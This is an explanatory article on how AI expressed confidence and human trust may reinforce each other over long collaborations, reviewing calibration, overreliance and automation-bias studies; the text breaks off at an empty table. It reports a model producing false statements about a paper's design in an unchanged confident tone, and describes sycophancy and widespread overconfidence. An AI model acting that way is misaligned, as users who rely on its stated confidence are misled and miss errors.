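# Feedback loops between human trust and AI confidence in long collaborations

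## The loop and the terms needed to describe it

A feedback loop between human trust and AI confidence may develop when a person works with an AI system for a long time. The system's confident answers raise the person's trust, so the person checks fewer answers and misses more errors. Trust then stays high or grows even though the system has become no more accurate. The idea comes from research on autopilots and process plants, where operators had to watch machines that seldom failed. It matters more in practice now that people use AI assistants for months at a time, often for work in which their own checking is the main safeguard against a wrong answer.

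### An analyst and her hundred answers

Suppose an analyst asks an AI assistant 100 questions in each working session, requesting figures from company filings, summaries of contracts and short calculations. Ten of the answers are wrong, but she does not know how many are wrong or which ones. Each session, she has to decide how many answers to check.

The error rate, *e*, is the share of the assistant's answers that are wrong, so *e* = 0.10. The checking rate, *v*, is the share of answers she examines well enough to have a chance of finding an error. Glancing at a number to see whether it looks plausible mostly does not count; opening the filing does. The detection rate, *d*, is the chance that a check of a wrong answer reveals the error. Say that *d* = 0.8, because some mistakes survive even a decent check. The catch rate is the share of all wrong answers that she finds. If she spreads her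 checks evenly over right and wrong answers, it equals *v* times *d*. (If she can tell which answers are doubtful and checks those first, she does better than that.)

The table shows what happens as she checks less, picking answers at random.

| Answers checked | Catch rate | Errors found, on average | Errors missed, on average | Sessions in which she finds no error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.80 | 8.0 | 2.0 | practically none |
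| 30 | 0.24 | 2.4 | 7.6 | about 6% |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.8 | 9.2 | about 42% |

To her, the assistant seems to have gone from two or three mistakes a session to fewer than one, and in two sessions out of five it seems perfect, though it hasn't changed. She could correct this impression by dividing the errors she found by the checks she made, which gives 8% in every row (still a little low, since *d* is below 1). The loop depends on people judging the assistant by how many mistakes they have found, without accounting for how many checks they made.

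Each answer also carries some expressed confidence, which is how sure the system says it is or sounds, whether through numbers, wording or tone. Both "I am 95% certain" and a flat statement with no hedge express confidence. Wording can also convey authority without giving the reader a source to open. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 pairs of chatbot answers and user replies. Among the answers that made a checkable claim or recommendation, 31.9% appealed to research, reports, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a written web address.

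Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. An assistant that says it is "90% sure" of each of 100 answers is perfectly calibrated if 90 are right, but that confidence doesn't help the analyst choose which ones to check. The term also applies to the user's trust, which is calibrated if the analyst believes about 90 of the answers are right. If she believes 98 are, she overtrusts the assistant.

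### Trust without reliance, reliance without trust

Trust is the user's belief about how likely the system is to be right or to do the job well. Reliance is acting on its output. In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review of research on how people use automatic systems, Lee and See make nearly the same distinction: "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior." Their attitude is based on beliefs but is not itself a belief. A belief is more useful to the analyst because she can compare it with *e*.

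Lee and See give cases where people trust automation but don't rely on it. Operators may trust an automatic system and intend to use it, yet have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Similarly, the analyst may be quite sure that the assistant could reconcile two ledgers and still do it by hand, because explaining the ledgers would take longer. People may also rely on a system without trusting it much. The review reports that operators with little confidence in their own manual control were more inclined to hand over to the automatic controller. An analyst who doubts the assistant's answer on Brazilian tax law may well use it anyway if she knows even less about the subject and has a report due at five.

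Checking can also change independently of trust. In the user study in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), participants planned tasks together with language models. Their trust rose from 3.62 before the task to 5.54 during it, on a seven-point scale, and they checked intermediate results less in the second half of the session. The paper attributes the decline in checking partly to fatigue, and participants were also hurrying to finish, so rising trust may not be the only cause. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users and found no detectable correlation between trusting a chatbot's answers and double-checking them (r = 0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.17). The survey measured each with one self-reported question, so the result is evidence against a moderate or strong linear link between reported trust and reported checking, but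 it cannot exclude a weak one. It also compares different people at one moment, whereas the loop concerns changes in the same person over time.

Some researchers remove the gap between trust and checking by defining trust as behaviour. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats trust as a reduced frequency of monitoring where monitoring is costly. The advantage is that checking, unlike belief, can be observed. But this definition makes "trust reduces checking" true by definition, so the claim can't be tested. It also counts an exhausted analyst who rarely checks as trusting, even if she thinks the assistant is mediocre. Lee and See objected to behavioural definitions in general because they mix up the effect of trust with the effects of workload and self-confidence.

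### When leaving answers unchecked is sensible

Overreliance means accepting output that is wrong, or checking less than the stakes justify. Either can happen without the other, and much confusion comes from treating every accepted error as a failure of judgement.

Suppose a check takes the analyst five minutes. Checking one answer saves her, on average, *e* times *d* times the time lost to a missed error. If a missed error leads to four hours of rework, a check saves 0.10 × 0.8 × 240, or about 19 minutes, so she should check every answer. If it leads to half an hour of rework, a check saves only 2.4 minutes, so she should check none. Her delegation is then efficient even though all ten errors reach her work.

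Biswas (2026) gives a similar example in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*. An AI system is right 80% of the time, partly right 10% and wrong 10%, and the user's best available policy is to accept its answers unchecked. A measure that counts one point for each wrong answer accepted and half a point for each partly right one gives an average overreliance of 0.15 per answer. Yet the user's regret, meaning the value lost compared with the best possible policy, is zero. Lee and See mention a similar possibility, that operators who seem lax may be balancing the time and effort of monitoring against the probability of failure about as well as anyone could.

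The same arithmetic shows how trust could lead a reasonable person to check less. Suppose the analyst, facing the errors that lose her four hours, comes to believe that only 2 answers in 100 are wrong. She now expects a check to save 0.02 × 0.8 × 240, or a little under four minutes. That is less than the five minutes a check takes, so she stops checking. Her reasoning is sound, but her estimate of *e* is off by a factor of five. If the assistant had improved to 2 errors in 100, the same decision would be correct. Drift is a change in trust or checking over sessions that the system's actual reliability does not explain, so the analyst has drifted only if her estimate is wrong.

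Checking also shows her what *e* is, a benefit that the calculation leaves out and that she loses when she stops.

### Reinforcing and balancing feedback

In a reinforcing feedback loop, a change has effects that push further in the same direction. In a balancing loop, the effects counteract the change. The analyst's situation contains both. When she finds a wrong revenue figure, her trust falls, she checks more answers next session, and she finds more of the errors that were there all along. This brings her belief closer to the truth. When she misses a wrong figure, nothing corrects her belief, and she counts the answer as a good one. Her trust holds or rises, she checks a little less, and she becomes more likely to miss the next wrong figure.

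Lee and See described this reinforcing loop for automation in general. They wrote that people may monitor highly trusted automation less often, "and so trust may continue to grow even if occasional faults occur." They also described a loop that sustains distrust, in which a person who distrusts a system does not use it, sees little of what it can do, and so has no reason to trust it more.

The correction weakens as the analyst checks less, which is when she needs it. Unless an error is obvious, she learns of it only through a check or through outcome feedback, which is information from outside the conversation about whether an answer was right (for example, a client's complaint). With ten checks a session, she finds less than one error on average by checking, and with no checks she finds none this way. Biswas's simulated users face the same asymmetry, since they learn the truth about the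 AI only when they verify and otherwise receive a noisier signal that leans towards optimism.

Occasional checks can keep a user safe in some settings. In the game-theoretic model of Bashir and colleagues, one user strategy is to monitor every round until a developer has behaved well for a set number of rounds, then monitor occasionally, returning to full monitoring after catching a violation. But a developer in that model is either safe or unsafe throughout, so one spot check is enough to find out which. In the analyst's case, errors are scattered among good answers. A random check finds an error 8% of the time, so she learns almost nothing from a clean result.

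### From control rooms to chatbots

The worry is older than language models. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about process plants and flight decks, where engineers had automated the routine work and left a human operator to watch for trouble. She noted that a company installs the automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether it is working properly. She expected operators to monitor poorly once the equipment had run acceptably for a long time. Requiring them to keep a written log would not fix this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Because automatic control could also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it was beyond control, she advised that "automatic systems should fail obviously."

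In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined three terms for problems with automation. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped, commonly after too many false alarms. Abuse is when designers or managers automate a function without regard for how it affects human performance. The trust loop is a proposed route to misuse, and the same loop in reverse leads to disuse. Laboratory experiments on complacency, meaning poor monitoring of reliable machines, developed around the same concerns.

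Language models rarely fail obviously. A model that gets a revenue figure wrong still produces a grammatical sentence with a plausible number in it. This is a silent error, one that gives no visible sign of failure when it happens. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of an AI system for literature reviews, argues that fluent, confident and well-structured output makes an assistant pleasant to use and can also reduce the felt need to check. After a short trial, 22 of the study's 63 participants said they would accept the system's summaries and reports without further checking. They were stating an intention, though, and the figure alone does not isolate the effect of fluency from everything else about the system.

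A language model also expresses its confidence in the same prose as its answer. Biswas and Lin observe that one assistant may generate a claim, name the authority for it and describe the supporting evidence. An analyst who asks "are you sure?" is therefore asking the same model whose answer she wants to check. Their study counts such a request as checking because chat logs don't record a user opening a filing in another window. The request belongs in *v* only if the reply gives her a real chance of finding the error.

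The user also influences the machine. A language model's output depends on what the user has typed, including any sign of approval or doubt, and assistants with memory features carry details about the user from one session into the next. Developers already know one failure of this kind as sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy. This influence weakens a contrast drawn by Lee and See, who noted that trust between two people is symmetrical, in that each is aware of the other's behaviour and trust, but that "there is no such symmetry" between people and machines. An autopilot, for example, flies the same way whether or not the pilot trusts it. Lee and See also warned that a synthetic conversational partner might lead people to attribute human characteristics to it and form false expectations. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) similarly cites a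 finding that smooth conversational interfaces for understanding AI advice can amplify overreliance.

### The four premises

Put together, the suspected loop rests on four claims, any of which could turn out to be false.

1. **Expressed confidence raises trust.** The analyst believes an answer more firmly when it sounds sure, whether or not it is more likely to be right.
2. **Trust reduces checking.** As her estimate of the assistant's accuracy goes up, *v* goes down, and it does so because of the estimate and not because she is tired or busy.
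3. **Unnoticed errors leave trust intact.** She treats an answer she never checked as a success, or at least does not hold it against the assistant.
4. **The model's confidence responds to the user.** What she writes, and how she has reacted before, alters how sure later answers sound.

If trust reduces checking and unnoticed errors leave trust intact, then trust that has risen too high can stay there. This could happen even with a boiler controller. An AI model's expressed confidence also pushes trust up, whether or not the model is accurate. If the model sounds equally sure whatever the user does, its confidence can raise her trust but her trust cannot raise its confidence, so the only loop is between her own trust and her checking. If the model gives firmer answers when she stops objecting, a second reinforcing path runs through the model, and the loop includes both parties.

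The premises may also hold in one kind of work and fail in another. A programmer whose code crashes on the first run learns of the error however little she checks, whereas the analyst's wrong revenue figure can go unnoticed in a spreadsheet for a year.

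## How a model's expressed confidence changes trust

The first premise is that an answer is more believable when the model sounds sure. This effect would be harmless if models sounded sure only when they were right, so it matters most where a model's stated confidence doesn't match its accuracy.

### Percentages, words and tone

Unless she asks for a percentage, the analyst mostly sees hedges ("this may be out of date") and statements without hedges. Researchers prefer numbers because they can compare them directly with accuracy. They either use the probabilities a model computes internally for each next word or ask the model to state a number. Commercial systems often hide the internal probabilities, so most recent tests ask the model. ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) warn in *ConfidenceBench* that the number it gives may partly reflect how the prompt was worded.

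Words like "high" and "medium" are vaguer than numbers as expressions of confidence. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) note in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* that one earlier study treated 75% as high confidence and another treated it as medium.

A model's tone may not indicate whether its statements are accurate. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) describes preparing that paper with help from Anthropic's model Fable 5. In the same exchange, the model produced accurate tables of results and three false statements about the paper's design, with no obvious change of tone. Sánchez caught the false statements by noticing inconsistencies and checking the source files. This is a single incident, but the analyst would face the same problem with a summary that mixes real figures and an invented explanation.

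### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of how far stated confidence departs from accuracy is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, a researcher sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |mean stated confidence − share right|

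Suppose the analyst's assistant states 99% confidence in 50 of its 100 answers and 95% in the other 50. Of the first 50, 47 are right (94%), a gap of 5 points. Of the other 50, 43 are right (86%), a gap of 9 points. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.07.

An ECE of zero doesn't guarantee that confidence is useful. The earlier assistant that was "90% sure" of all 100 answers, and right on 90, has an ECE of zero. So does an assistant that states 100% confidence on 80 answers and gets them all right, then states 50% on the other 20 and gets ten right. The analyst can cover every error by checking only those 20 answers from the second assistant, but she would have to check all 100 from the first. The Brier score distinguishes the two. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better.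 The first assistant scores 0.09 and the second scores 0.05.

### How well current models' confidence matches their accuracy

Models released in the past year range from slightly underconfident to wildly overconfident, and the same model can be either, depending on the job.

Sánchez's audit is the closest to the analyst's work. Six models answered 41 questions, three times each, from a folder of synthetic financial documents, and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested a model on much harder problems. The model chose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and then tried to settle them. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) asked models to name the person who wrote a given text.

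| Task | Model | Mean stated confidence | Share right | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial documents | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.5% | 82.9% | Sánchez |
| Financial documents | Fable 5 | 91.8% | 89.4% | Sánchez |
| Open conjectures | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | 61.7% | 10.3% | Khaitan and colleagues |
| Naming an author | Fable 5.2 | 17.5% | 27.0% | *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* |
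| Naming an author | GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.9% | 10.9% | same |
| Naming an author | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43% | 5% | same |

The document rows are for the easier condition, in which the folder held only the relevant files. GPT-5.6 Sol stated 90% or more on all 123 of its answers there, so its confidence could not have helped anyone choose which answers to check. Some of its 16-point gap may come from grading errors, since an audit found that the automatic grader had rejected some correct answers over details such as date formats. The gap in the conjecture result would probably be smaller on problems someone else had chosen, because a model that picks the problems it rates highly will tend to pick ones it has overrated.

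How well a model's confidence matches its accuracy depends heavily on the task. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's mean confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy. This is the same model that was 16 points too sure about financial documents. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) measured overconfidence in a set of specialised models that judge whether a text contains made-up claims. The dataset accounted for 58% of the variation and the choice of model for only 15%. A user who has learned how far to discount an assistant's confidence in one kind of work may therefore discount it by the wrong amount in another.

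Newer models are not reliably better calibrated. In ConfidenceBench, which put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, expected calibration error (ECE, where lower is better) ranged from 0.067 for GPT-5 to 0.344 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which was released after several models that scored better. One human volunteer with internet access scored 0.053. GPT-6 Sol still overstated its accuracy by 8.4 to 16.0 points on the medical tests in *Jev in Medicine* (2026). *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) found that all eight models it tested were overconfident on average on MMMU-Pro, a university-level test with images. Claude Sonnet 5 did best, with an ECE of 0.108.

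Even when a model's confidence is too high or too low overall, it can help a user tell which answers are more likely to be right. In that last study, the more confident answers were usually more accurate. But this doesn't hold for every task. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six models to judge an author's age and correlated each model's confidence with whether it was right. Only Fable 5 showed a positive correlation, and it was weak (0.12). Three models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, were slightly more confident when they were wrong.

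### Learning to reinterpret a machine's percentages

None of this would mislead people who could learn what a model's stated confidence actually means. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested whether they can. Each of 200 participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw an AI's answer as to which colour had the most dots, with its confidence rounded to the nearest 10%. The participant judged whether the AI was right and found out immediately. Every colour had the same number of dots, so participants could beat chance only by learning what the percentages meant.

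The AI was right half the time in all four conditions. What differed was the confidence it showed.

| Condition | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

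Li and Steyvers modelled each participant's belief with a linear-in-log-odds transformation. Write *c* for the AI's stated confidence and *p* for the participant's belief that the AI is right. Then:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* + *w* × ln(*c* / (1 − *c*))

The logarithm of the odds is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below. So *b*, the baseline trust, determines what the participant believes when the AI states 50%. The sensitivity *w* measures how strongly the participant's belief changes with the stated percentage. A participant with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 takes every percentage at face value. If *w* = 0, the participant ignores the percentages. A participant with a negative *w* becomes less convinced as the AI's stated confidence rises.

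At the start, the average participant had *b* = 0.60 and *w* = 0.69. A person with these values gives an answer stated at 50% confidence a 65% chance of being right, and one stated at 90% an 89% chance. Newcomers therefore took high confidence almost at face value and trusted answers with middling confidence more than the stated figure. This supports the first premise fairly directly, at least for people who don't yet know anything about the machine.

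Beliefs then change by a Rescorla–Wagner rule, a standard model of learning from surprise. After each trial the participant compares the outcome *g* (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) with the belief *p*. The difference, *δ* = *g* − *p*, is the prediction error, and it moves both parameters:

new *b* = *b* + *α* × *δ*

new *w* = *w* + *α′* × *δ* × ln(*c* / (1 − *c*))

The learning rates *α* and *α′* set how large a step the participant takes. Each has one value for trials when the AI was right and another for trials when it was wrong.

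When the AI states 90% confidence, the average newcomer in the overconfident condition believes it has a 0.89 chance of being right. If it is wrong, *δ* = −0.89. The fitted rates for wrong answers in that condition were *α* = 0.46 and *α′* = 0.05, and ln(0.9 / 0.1) is about 2.2. Baseline trust falls from 0.60 to 0.60 − 0.46 × 0.89 = 0.19. Sensitivity falls only from 0.69 to 0.69 − 0.05 × 0.89 × 2.2 = 0.59. The next time the AI states 90%, the participant gives it an 82% chance of being right, down from 89%. If it states 50%, the participant gives it a 55% chance, down from 65%.

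If the AI had been right, *δ* would have been only +0.11, and belief in the next 90% answer would have risen from 89% to 92%. A confident error lowers trust more than twice as much as a confident success raises it, mainly because the error is more surprising.

The unequal learning rates determine what people learn from right and wrong answers. In the overconfident condition, wrong answers moved baseline trust more than right answers did (0.46 against 0.29), while right answers moved sensitivity far more (0.55 against 0.05). Participants came to distrust the AI in general after its confident errors, but learned from its confident successes that its highest percentages were still informative. By the last trial, baseline trust (*b*) had dropped to −1.9, so they gave an answer stated at 50% about a 13% chance of being right. For the underconfident AI, right answers moved baseline trust more (0.51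 against 0.14). Li and Steyvers conclude that people prioritise the most informative errors. The rates are consistent with this, but they are estimates from a model that matched 75% of individual judgements, and we can't tell from them whether anyone was following a strategy.

When confidence was reversed, 44% of participants never got reliably above chance, against fewer than 15% in each of the other conditions. Among those who failed, average sensitivity to the percentages ended near zero, which means most had stopped using them without working out that they were reversed.

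Learning when to trust the AI was easier in the experiment than it would be in a workplace. Participants saw every outcome immediately, and the percentages were so informative that an ideal observer could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time from confidence alone. GPT-5.6 Sol stated nearly all its answers about financial documents at the top of the scale, so users could learn almost nothing from its confidence about which answers to trust. The session also lasted about nine minutes and involved only one task.

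### Confidence without outcomes

When people don't find out whether an AI's answers were right, they mostly fail to notice that its stated confidence doesn't match its accuracy. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people whether photographs were from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants answered first, then saw an AI's answer with its confidence as a percentage, then made a final decision. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised it as overconfident.

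When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 70% of the time if it was overconfident, 57% if it was calibrated and 40% if it was underconfident. They also gave up a correct answer for a wrong one more often with the overconfident AI (41% of the time) than with the calibrated one (28%). Working with the overconfident AI raised people's accuracy by 7 points, compared with 12 for the calibrated AI.

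Yet the three groups did not differ detectably in how much they said they trusted the AI. If trust means a general opinion of the system, this result counts somewhat against the premise that expressed confidence changes trust. The result makes sense if people applied the same moderate trust to every percentage, so that higher percentages made each answer look more likely to be right without changing their opinion of the AI. A researcher who only asked the analyst "how much do you trust the assistant?" could miss this effect.

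Fregosi and colleagues found that confidence expressed in words has a similar effect. Their 184 participants solved 20 logic puzzles, then saw advice from a simulated AI that described itself as highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could revise their answers. Half the advice was right. The researchers called advice calibrated if it was right and given with high confidence or wrong and given with slight confidence. Miscalibrated advice was wrong with high confidence or right with slight confidence. Calibrated advice raised accuracy by 20 points, and miscalibrated advice raised it by 2.

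| | High confidence | Medium confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias (dropping a right answer for wrong advice, relative to keeping it) | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Conservatism bias (rejecting right advice, relative to accepting it) | 0.53 | 1.44 | 5.96 |
| Average rating of usefulness, out of 4 | 2.48 | 2.24 | 1.87 |

Participants were more likely to accept wrong advice when the model expressed high confidence, and much more likely to reject correct advice when it expressed low confidence. They also rated more confident advice as more useful, by a margin several times larger than the gap between calibrated and miscalibrated advice (2.21 against 2.09).

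Some of the gap between 20 points and 2 may come from puzzle difficulty, because everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, and the calibrated and miscalibrated advice came with different puzzles. Some of the result also follows from the definition of miscalibrated advice, which here always misleads the reader. Real assistants usually express too much confidence in all their answers, which is closer to the photograph experiment.

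### Confidence that rubs off on the user

A confident assistant may also change how sure people are of themselves. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people predicted from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and 40 alone again. Each time, they stated their own confidence before seeing anything from the AI. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its stated confidence averaged 80.4%.

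During the middle stage, participants' average self-confidence moved closer to 80.4%, as some became more confident and others less. In the final stage, without the AI, their confidence returned only part of the way to its original level. Their accuracy, about 64% without help, didn't change. The shift was harmful for most participants because they were already overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards its confidence made them more overconfident. Before the AI was introduced, more confident participants were slightly more accurate (a correlation of 0.17), but afterwards this relationship was no longer detectable.

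Immediate feedback weakened the effect. Participants who saw whether they were right after each prediction showed no significant shift by the final stage. No group worked alone throughout, so practice could explain some of the shift in the other groups.

It's less clear how this affects the loop. A person who is surer of her own judgement may overrule the assistant more often. The study found signs of this among people who used the AI as an adviser: those with worse-calibrated self-confidence were less likely to follow its predictions, whether right or wrong. People's confidence in the final, joint decision was closer to the AI's, differing by about 3 points on average, compared with 8 points for confidence in their own first answer. The gap was also about 3 points when their final answer agreed with the AI's, but about 7 when it did not. If the analyst decides whether to check the finished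 figure based on how sure she is of it, her confidence already reflects the assistant's.

### Visible errors turn confidence against the system

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) provides the strongest evidence against a simple version of the premise. It used a betting game in which people watched a confident system fail. In each of 60 rounds, participants saw a question, a simulated AI's answer and its confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and then learned whether it was right. The questions had fictional premises so that nobody could look up the answers.

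One group saw an AI whose confidence tracked its accuracy throughout. Another saw ten such rounds, then five confidently wrong answers in a row, then 45 normal rounds. The second group bet about 5 cents a round on average, against 7 for the first. A follow-up varied the number of errors. By its final 20 rounds, people who had seen five errors had relearned what the AI's percentages meant and were almost as good as the others at judging when it was right (90% against 92%), but they were still wary of acting on those judgments and bet 5.3 cents instead of 6.8.

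In that follow-up, a single confident error reduced bets by an estimated half a cent, which could have been chance. Three errors cut bets by 0.8 cents and five by 1.4, but seven or nine did not cut them further. Correct answers stated with low confidence also reduced bets, though by less than confident errors did.

This limits how far the result applies to the analyst. If she checks ten answers a session, she finds fewer than one error on average, and those errors come days apart. She might see five errors in a row, each revealed immediately, only if the assistant failed on a whole category of question. The game also took less than seven minutes, so "lasting" here means for dozens of rounds.

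Telling people that an AI is overconfident can also make them trust its answers too little. In a second experiment with the city photographs, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or calibrated, and gave them feedback during ten practice tasks. This time, 74% of those with the overconfident AI recognised the problem, but they also lost trust in its answers, which were as accurate as before. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they kept their own answer 80% of the time, compared with 73% in the calibrated group. Their accuracy rose by 8 points with the AI's help, only slightly more than the 7 points for people who had been told nothing. The experiment combined the warning with the feedback, so it can't separate their effects, but people struggled to discount the AI's confidence without also discounting its answers.

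### When confidence raises trust and when it destroys it

Most of these findings fit together once we account for whether users see outcomes. In Li and Steyvers's model, stated confidence sets the user's initial belief about the system's accuracy, and outcomes then correct it. If the user learns at the same rate from right and wrong answers, the upward and downward adjustments balance when the belief equals the system's actual accuracy, however confident the system sounds. A user who sees no outcomes has no prediction error to learn from and keeps the initial belief.

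The initial belief can be badly off. If the average newcomer from the dots experiment read GPT-5.6 Sol's answers about financial documents, stated with 98.5% confidence, the formula predicts that they would give each answer about a 97% chance of being right. The model was right on 83%, so that reader would expect 3 errors in 100 answers and get 17. This is a long extrapolation from a result about coloured dots, but the direction agrees with the results for photographs and logic puzzles.

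When users can't easily tell whether an answer is right, they are more likely to believe it if the model expresses confidence. They lose trust when they see several confident answers turn out wrong, or learn from someone else that the confidence is inflated, and they can then trust the system less than its accuracy warrants.

The same person may see some of a model's errors and miss others. An analyst can tell that a short calculation is wrong when a column doesn't add up, but a wrong contract summary may sit unopened for months. The errors she sees may also lower her trust in the summaries. When Dhuliawala and colleagues made the AI confidently wrong on only one of two kinds of question, mathematics or trivia, bets on that kind fell by 0.94 cents. Bets on the other kind fell by 0.53 cents, although the AI had not been made confidently wrong on those questions.

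## How trust reduces checking

The loop continues only if the analyst's trust in her assistant makes her check its work less. Psychologists began testing this link in the early 1990s with people who supervised automatic equipment, and found that people can become bad at noticing the failures of a machine that mostly works. It has been harder to show that trust is the cause, including in research on language models.

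### Supervising an imperfect monitor

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers use a simple computer flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. The volunteers steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions. The volunteers had to spot any malfunctions the routine missed. For some volunteers, the routine caught the same share throughout, either 87.5% or about 56%. For others, it switched between the two rates every ten minutes.

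People with the constant routine found about a third of the malfunctions it missed, while people with the alternating routine found about four in five. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. These figures are catch rates, *v* times *d*, so a low rate could mean people looked at the gauges less often or looked without taking in what they saw.

In another experiment, the volunteers only had to watch the gauges. They were very efficient at finding the malfunctions that the routine missed, whether or not its reliability was constant. This is evidence against the idea that trust alone reduces checking, because people had as much reason to trust the routine as before. They missed its failures only when they had other work. Trust may still determine which task a busy person neglects. The analyst always has other work, so her situation is closer to the first experiment.

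The experimenters varied the routine's reliability, though, not people's trust in it. Volunteers whose routine varied in reliability may have trusted it less, or the variation may have kept them alert. They could also check a gauge in a second, whereas the analyst has to find a filing, open it and locate the right line, so she has much more reason to skip the check.

### Complacency and automation bias

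In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research that followed. In their account, complacency arises when other tasks compete with monitoring for the operator's attention. Automation bias concerns the use of decision aids and produces two kinds of error: overlooking a problem that the aid didn't point out (an omission error) and following a wrong recommendation (a commission error).

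An analyst makes an omission error if the assistant's summary of a contract leaves out a termination clause and she never looks for one. She makes a commission error if she copies the assistant's wrong revenue figure into her report while the filing with the right one is open on her other screen.

Parasuraman and Manzey argue that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. If they are right, trust could reduce *d* as well as *v*, because a person may open the correct document and still miss the discrepancy. Suppose the analyst goes from checking 30 answers in 100 to checking 20, and also reads less carefully, so her detection rate drops from 0.8 to 0.6. Her catch rate then halves, from 0.24 to 0.12. Counting only her checks would understate the decline, because they fall by just a third.

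Their review found complacency in both experts and novices, and simple practice did not overcome it. Training and instructions did not prevent automation bias either. So the analyst's years of experience don't guarantee that she will keep checking closely.

### What workers report and what they do

In 2025, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 knowledge workers for *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*. The workers described 936 occasions on which they had used generative AI at work. Respondents who were more confident that the AI could do the task reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own ability to do it reported more.

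The premise predicts this pattern, but other things could also produce it. People are likely to be more confident in an AI when the task is easy, and easy tasks require less thought anyway. Critical thinking also includes more than checking, such as working out what to ask for. The survey relied on people's own accounts of how much critical thinking they did, and someone who read carelessly may sincerely remember reading carefully.

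Pyae's survey of chatbot users found no detectable correlation between trust and double-checking. This may not conflict with the knowledge workers' results, since Pyae asked about chatbot answers in general and the knowledge workers described particular tasks. An analyst who trusts the assistant's summaries but doubts its tax advice might check only the tax advice and report moderate trust overall.

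Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, observed people working instead of relying on self-reports. Twenty designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists had half an hour to build a model predicting which employees would leave a company, using a coding agent that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The data didn't record who had left, so participants had to construct a substitute for that information. Left to itself, the agent built the substitute from the same variables it then used to make predictions, which made its reported accuracy of around 90% or more meaningless. Of the 15 trained models that participants submitted, 11 had this flaw.

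Participants who trusted the agent more felt more confident and satisfied and found the work less taxing, but their notebooks were no better or worse. Participants' stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they stayed. How much they actually delegated mattered more. Those who handed over more finished more of the task but were also more likely to submit an invalid solution.

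Ma and colleagues found that experts more often broke the problem into parts and examined the agent's output critically, while novices more often copied it and gave it a superficial look. Because the study had only 20 participants, Ma and colleagues treat these findings as hypotheses to test. Some apparent trust in other studies may be a lack of expertise, because a person who doesn't know what a valid substitute would look like gains little by inspecting the one the agent made.

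### People with an AI stop saying "I don't know"

Before people decide to check an answer, they have to notice that they might be wrong. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether access to an AI affects this earlier step. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform or the vehicle a character drives, and could always decline to answer. Some also had advice from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers deliberately chose questions that the model nearly always got wrong, because following a usually correct adviser would have been sensible.

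In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and received nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Participants | Paid for accuracy? | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
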